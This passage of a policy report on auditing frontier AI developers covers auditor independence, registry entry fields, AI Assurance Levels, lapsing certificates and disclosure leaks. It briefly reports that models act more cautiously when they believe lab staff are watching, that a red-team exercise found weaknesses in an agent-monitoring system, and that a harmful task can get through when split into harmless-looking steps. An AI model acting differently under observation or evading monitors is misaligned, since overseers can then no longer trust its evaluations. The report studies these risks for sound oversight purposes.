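Companies also worry about facing different rules in each state. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes a growing patchwork of state obligations, and Illinois has added the first annual audit requirement. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require third-party audits and block state laws on AI development for three years. One national audit would be cheaper and easier to compare. But if Congress blocked the state laws before a federal auditing system was ready, the country could have no mandatory audits for part of those three years.

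The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the sudden rise in demand could bring in firms that know how to inspect documents but can't tell whether a test of M was any good. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments monitor the number of qualified auditors and support training or new entrants if there are too few. Large accounting firms could also work with small specialist groups. In the meantime, a narrow audit by competent people would be more valuable than a broad one by people who weren't qualified to do it.

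Every additional auditor is another person whom a spy could bribe or whose laptop a thief could steal. Rotating auditors increases this risk. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, so a lottery that sent a new team of six each year would expose Anthropic's files to 30 outsiders in five years. Auditors who work for several developers could also carry secrets between them. Keeping the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and letting only a few team members see them reduces these risks. X might reasonably ask for longer appointments, perhaps three years, as long as it couldn't choose or dismiss the auditor.

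A government or an industry could capture a single overseer more easily than several competing ones, and the recent changes at the PCAOB and the pressure on CAISI make this a realistic concern. But if there were several overseers, X could look for the most lenient. A better protection might be to keep one national overseer and let states such as Illinois and California examine the same audits and publish their disagreements.

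### How to check the verifier's work

The most direct way to check an auditor is to have a second team repeat some of its work. The auditor would have to record its procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for that team to follow them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors register their questions and criteria before they see any results. If X's auditor later drops a question, the second team can ask why.

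The second team should have nothing to gain from the result. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the readings were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for the first auditor's clients. AI has no obvious equivalent yet. A government laboratory or a university could do this if it had enough computing power and X could not veto its access.

X could also obstruct both teams by withholding files. Brundage and colleagues propose quick mediation of access disputes. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. The auditor would then depend less on X's goodwill, because refusing would damage X's result.

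Employees can reveal problems that aren't in the files. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that fear weakens an audit whatever the reason for the dismissals.

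A company needs rules on confidential information, so a safer arrangement would state in writing what employees may tell the auditor and give them a way to do so without their manager's knowledge. According to CalMatters, the California report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Brundage and colleagues also mention rewards for whistleblowers, which would encourage reports but could attract some weak ones.

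People need a way to complain about an auditor without going through the auditor or the developer. California's new registry will accept such complaints, but the agency that runs it doesn't have to investigate or publish them. If a developer complained that its auditor was incompetent, the agency would also have to work out whether the developer was right or just wanted a more lenient one.

Legal liability could deter auditors from signing conclusions without doing the work. But if an auditor could be ruined by any disaster it failed to foresee, it might refuse to reach firm conclusions or leave the field. A nonprofit that charges no fees could hardly afford insurance against a billion-dollar claim. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, while ensuring that injured people still have someone to sue. A court could then hold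 an auditor liable for inventing an interview but excuse an honest mistake about M.

Losing a licence is a serious penalty, but the threat of it did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. With so few AI auditors, a regulator may be even more reluctant to revoke a licence. If only four firms were qualified to audit frontier developers, losing one would remove a quarter of them. Smaller penalties would be easier to impose, such as banning the lead auditor who signed a false report, suspending the firm from auditing one subject, or making it pay another team to repeat the audit.

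## What should a registry entry say, and what could readers infer from it?

Even if a competent auditor has examined Developer X and a second team has repeated part of the work, the public still needs somewhere to read the result. Existing and planned registers mostly list companies, auditors and filings. A useful entry about an audit would need much more detail, because readers can't look up what it leaves out in the confidential records.

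### Eleven fields

The table lists the fields an entry could contain and the mistakes readers could make if one were missing. "Suggested here" marks details that go beyond published proposals, laws and existing practice.

| Field | What a reader might wrongly believe without it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | That "testing verified" means M is safe | Brundage and colleagues want "verifiable, scoped claims"; printing the exact wording is suggested here |
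| Standard and version | That X met its current policy, when the auditor used last year's | ISO certificates name the standard and its year; the version of a company's own policy is suggested here |
| Models and period | That the result also covers a newer model or later months | Brundage and colleagues; SOC 2 reports |
| Exclusions, with reasons | That the auditor examined everything important | Brundage and colleagues |
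| Verifier and conflicts of interest | That a firm living off X's fees is independent | AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard; Illinois law |
| Access granted | That the auditor read the logs, when X only described them | AEF-1 |
| Level of assurance | That a three-week check deserves as much trust as a year-long one | Brundage and colleagues |
| Verdict with exceptions | That X missed nothing, or that one missed test is as bad as twelve | Brundage and colleagues; SOC 2 reports; a count of exceptions is suggested here |
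| Reasons for redactions | That the missing text is harmless, or that it is damning | Illinois law; METR's reviews |
| Expiry | That the result still holds after X has changed the system | Brundage and colleagues; ISO certificates |
| History of changes | That the verdict was always this good | Suggested here, following METR's practice |

Other guidance addresses some of the same questions. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their own tests are rigorous. STREAM currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives advice to third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which nine countries and the European Union belong. Canada's innovation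 department, ISED, calls most strongly for openness. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible.

The "access granted" field should list interviews separately. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people and can get nothing done with a million documents alone. METR's 2025 pilot review is a good model for this field. METR listed three kinds of non-public evidence (existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees) and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on them.

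Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, both worry that auditors who work at a company's offices will become too friendly with its staff to criticize them. A conflicts field limited to money would miss this problem, so an entry could also state how long the team has worked at X's offices.

The "models" field should also describe the test conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. In August, the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. Krywko writes that they tended to be more cautious with people they took for AI lab employees. Readers would therefore want to know which tools and safeguards M had during the tests, and whether the testers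 posed as ordinary users.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers may overrate an outside check if its level of assurance isn't stated. METR corrected such an overestimate of its early pilots in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to prevent this sort of misunderstanding. They published these estimates of feasibility in January 2026.

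| Level | Time and access | What the auditor has to assume | Confidence in the conclusion | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | That the company's statements are largely true | The auditor found no glaring problems | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; samples of logs, computing records, decision records, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor can catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
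| AAL-3, high | Several years; the inner workings of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to expert designers | The conclusion should hold even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Infeasible at the time; possibly late 2027 |

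They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI.

The assurance level measures how much evidence supports the conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Many readers would probably take "AAL-3" for a better safety grade than "AAL-1", so the entry should place the level next to the verdict and explain it in words, such as "moderate confidence in this verdict".

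Readers can also check the level against other fields. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, so if an entry lists AAL-3 and names the company as the source of the fee, one of the two must be wrong. A three-week audit labelled AAL-2 should raise similar doubts.

### Pilots since January 2026

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announced plans for audit pilots at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. No audit with an AAL label seems to be public yet, though a company may have commissioned one privately.

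METR's recent work comes closest. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its assessment of four companies as a pilot and calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

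The access METR's team has at Anthropic looks at least comparable to AAL-2. It would fall short of AAL-3 if model architecture is off limits, as Reuters reported, because AAL-3 auditors may examine any system. But outsiders can only guess the level from news reports, so a registry entry should state the auditor's own assessment of it.

### Certificates that lapse when the system changes

Brundage and colleagues call their proposal for certificates that lapse automatically "live certification". It would work roughly as follows for M:

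1. The certificate names the version of M, its safety settings and the way customers reach it, and defines which changes are "material".
2. X warns the auditor before it makes such a change.
3. Someone also monitors M for changes that X didn't announce.
4. After a material change, the certificate carries a warning or drops to a lower status until the auditor has reviewed the change.

How often something is checked would depend on how fast it changes. An auditor might review X's governance once or twice a year and each new release when it comes out, while software monitors M's behaviour continuously. A simpler alternative is a certificate with a short fixed term.

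The hardest part is deciding which changes are material, because the industry has no agreed definition. Suppose X adjusts M's safety filter every week, and each review takes ten days. M's certificate would almost never be valid if every adjustment counted as material, but if only retraining counted, X could remove the filter and keep the certificate. The entry should list the changes that invalidate the certificate. At AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, a certificate might lapse only if X admits to a change.

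Brundage and colleagues also propose a public assurance tracker run by an oversight body. It would show each company's stated policies, applicable regulations, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, with updates after material changes. An entry with all eleven fields could also serve as the public summary they recommend for each audit.

A tracker would invite readers to compare companies. METR deliberately avoided drawing attention to comparisons of companies' capabilities or safety in its Frontier Risk Report. A company may also argue harder over the wording of an entry that will appear beside its competitors' entries. A fixed template, agreed before the audit starts, would leave less room for dispute.

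### A complete entry for Developer X

Suppose X releases M on 20 March 2028 after running all twelve required tests. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1. Before releasing M, X ran every dangerous-capability test that its safety policy required. 2. X responded to the results as the policy required. |
| Standard | X's safety policy, version 4, in force on 20 March 2028 |
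| Model and period | M, release version, with the safety filters and tools that customers get; tests and decisions from 24 January to 20 March 2028 |
| Exclusions | X's internal models, versions adapted for single customers, and protection of the weights. The contract did not cover them. |
| Verifier and conflicts | Auditor Y. X chose Y and paid a fixed fee, equal to 12 per cent of Y's annual income. Nobody on the team owns shares in X. One specialist left X in 2026. |
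| Access | Logs and raw answers for all twelve tests, computing records, minutes of the release meeting, and nine interviews without managers present. Y did not see M's training data. |
| Level of assurance | AAL-2: moderate confidence. Y would probably have missed a sophisticated deception. |
| Verdict | Claim 1: met, twelve of twelve tests, no exceptions. Claim 2: met, no exceptions. |
| Redactions | Letters replace the tests' names (public safety). X cut one paragraph about monitoring (security). Y read the full text and found that neither cut affects the verdict. |
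| Expiry | 20 October 2028, or earlier if X retrains M, weakens a filter or gives M new tools |
| History | 20 April 2028: first published |

The two claims have separate verdicts because Y can check the first mostly by counting, while the second requires judgement. The entry omits M's scores and whether any of them crossed a danger threshold. Customers would find this information useful, and the reasons for omitting it are discussed further below.

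### The same entry with one missed test

Now suppose Y finds that X never ran Test C, which concerns biology, before the release. The claims and most of the other fields stay the same, but these would change:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Claim 1: not met. X ran eleven of twelve tests and did not run Test C (biology) before release. Claim 2: met for eleven tests; no conclusion about Test C. |
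| X's explanation | Staff believed that Test D covered the same skill. Y disagrees. |
| Expiry | 20 July 2028, or earlier on the same conditions as before |
| History | 20 April 2028: first published. 12 May 2028: X ran Test C on the release version, and Y checked that X responded to the result as its policy required. The verdict on claim 1 stands because the test came after the release. |

Without a history of the entry's changes, X could replace the entry in May with one reading "twelve of twelve", and a customer who arrived in June would never learn that M had been on sale for weeks without a required test. METR already keeps this kind of history voluntarily. When it updated its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR (2026) published both versions and an appendix listing the differences.

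A pass/fail verdict also limits what readers learn, because X would get the same fail as a developer that had skipped all twelve tests. An auditor who thinks this is unfair may be tempted to pass X and leave out the exception. X could also get a pass by softening the claim from "every test" to "followed its testing policy in all material respects", so the exact claim needs its own field.

A graded scale, such as "met", "minor exceptions", "serious exceptions" and "not met", would distinguish X from the worse developer. But two auditors without shared rules could grade the same missing test differently, as they could under the severity scale that the PCAOB's staff propose.

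Narrative verdicts can convey more than a pass or a grade. For example, METR once agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a risk but rejected the evidence for it. However, narratives are slow to read and hard to compare, and developers can bargain over the wording. X's entry therefore combines a fixed verdict, a count and a sentence of explanation. The count alone wouldn't be enough, because "eleven of twelve" doesn't show which test X missed, and some tests matter much more than others.

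### How a true entry can mislead

The first entry could be accurate in every field and still give a false impression of X. Suppose X's engineers also use a more capable model, N, internally and allow it to change X's own code. The entry excludes "internal models", so it doesn't cover N. A reader who sees "twelve of twelve, no exceptions" may conclude that X is careful, even though nobody has tested its most dangerous model.

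Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. It can also happen in other ways. X might change M's tools or filters after the audit. M might refuse a dangerous request in a single chat but carry it out when another program directs M through a series of harmless-looking steps. X might defend its customer service well against intruders but leave the servers that store M's weights exposed.

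In May 2026, METR noted in a footnote to its review of Anthropic's section on automated research that the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. If a registry had shortened the result to "Anthropic: risk very low", most readers would have missed this exclusion.

One remedy is to show the scope as a fraction next to the verdict, such as "covers one of the five models X uses". Y could check that number against X's computing records, though at AAL-2 Y could still miss a model that X was hiding. X may object that this reveals how many projects it has. "One of several" would keep the total confidential and still warn readers that the verdict doesn't cover every model.

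### What averages and counts give away

An entry can also reveal more than its author intended, especially when someone combines it with other facts.

Suppose a registry reports that four developers had an average of 5.5 safety incidents last year, or 22 in total. A developer that had 7 can work out that the other three had 15 combined. If a newspaper has reported that one of those three had 9, the developer can also work out that the remaining two had 6 combined. Three developers that pooled their figures could calculate the fourth's exactly.

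Rounding helps a little. If the registry rounds the average to 6, the total could be from 22 to 25, so X learns only that the other three had between 15 and 18 combined.

Frequent updates to a running total reveal incidents one at a time. If the total was 7 at the end of June and 8 at the end of July, one new incident entered the register in July. Each developer knows whether it was responsible, and everyone else may guess which developer was if one suddenly took a model offline that month. An annual total would hide the month, and it would hide the incident better if there were several others that year.

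### Why noise works badly for small numbers

Statistical agencies sometimes protect people by adding random noise to published figures. In a common method, the agency draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones rare. With scale *b*, the chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−*t*/*b*), and its standard deviation is √2 × *b*.

If the registry uses a noise scale of 1, adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), so nobody can be sure whether a particular incident is in the count. This kind of guarantee is called differential privacy.

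The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is trivial for a count of 200 but very large for a count of two or three:

- the published figure is off by more than 1 about 37 per cent of the time;
- a reader who tries to tell a true count of two from a true count of three will be wrong about 30 per cent of the time;
- if the true count rises from two to three, the published figures will show a fall about 28 per cent of the time.

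That protects only a single incident. If a developer might have had up to five incidents, the registry would need a scale of 5 to hide whether there were any. The standard deviation would then be about 7, making a count of three meaningless.

Repeated publication can also undo the protection. If the registry added fresh noise to the same count every week for a year, a reader could average the 52 figures and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.2. The registry would have to draw the noise once and reuse the result. Noise may become useful if thousands of companies report incidents, but with a handful of frontier developers it destroys most of the information the registry would publish.

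### A date that reveals a capability

Suppose developer X's public safety policy defines its third biology threshold as the point at which a model could substantially help someone with basic laboratory training grow a dangerous pathogen. A registry then adds an entry for X's model M: "M: third biology threshold reached, 14 February 2028". The entry contains no test questions or answers, but anyone can look up the definition and learn what M can do.

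The date adds to the risk. If X hasn't finished its safeguards, a thief knows that M's weights are worth stealing now. Competitors learn that the capability is achievable and can compare the date with what they know about X's computing power to estimate how much the capability required. But leaving the line out also has a drawback, because it would help a health agency to prepare and a customer to ask about safeguards.

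Marking a model's status "withheld" reveals that the model is above the threshold if the registry uses that word only for such models. To avoid this, the registry would have to withhold the status of harmless models too, and their developers would lose a chance to reassure people. Other fields can also reveal a model's status. If a developer's policy requires special safeguards only above the threshold, an entry confirming those safeguards would show that the model had crossed it, unless the developer also used them as a precaution on weaker models.

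Live certification creates a similar leak. If M's certificate lapses on 3 June, competitors may guess that X has just retrained M and will soon release a new version.

### Delay, coarser categories and restricted access

Delay works best for secrets that lose their value over time. X could have 90 days to finish its safeguards before the registry publishes the threshold entry. But if customers use M for only six months before X replaces it, they spend half that time without the warning. The registry should inform officials at once, publish as soon as the safeguards are ready, and treat 90 days as a maximum. Delay doesn't protect the figures behind the four-developer average, because X can subtract its own figure just as easily a year later.

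Broad ranges suit incident counts. A registry could publish "0 to 5", "6 to 20" or "more than 20" instead of the exact number. Readers would then miss a rise from one incident to five, while a rise from five to six would look large because it changes the range. Anyone who already knew that the count was five would also learn that there had been another incident. Updating the ranges only once a year would reduce this problem, but readers would wait longer to learn that the count had risen.

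Restricted access lets officials or vetted researchers see the exact figures and look for patterns that the public can't see. The public has to trust these readers to notice a problem and speak up. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and some of the IAEA's confidential reports reached news agencies almost at once. Restricted access would be more useful to everyone else if these readers had a written right to publish their conclusions without the underlying figures.

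These remedies should apply only to the fields that need them. The claim, scope, access, conflicts and number of missed tests reveal little that would help a thief or a competitor, so the registry can publish them immediately. It is harder to decide when to publish that a certificate has lapsed. The registry could hide the exact date of a change by updating all its entries on the first day of each month, but a hospital might then rely on M's certificate for up to a month after X had removed a filter. The customer's need to know seems more important than keeping X's release schedule secret, so the registry should mark the certificate as lapsed on the same day and leave out the reason.
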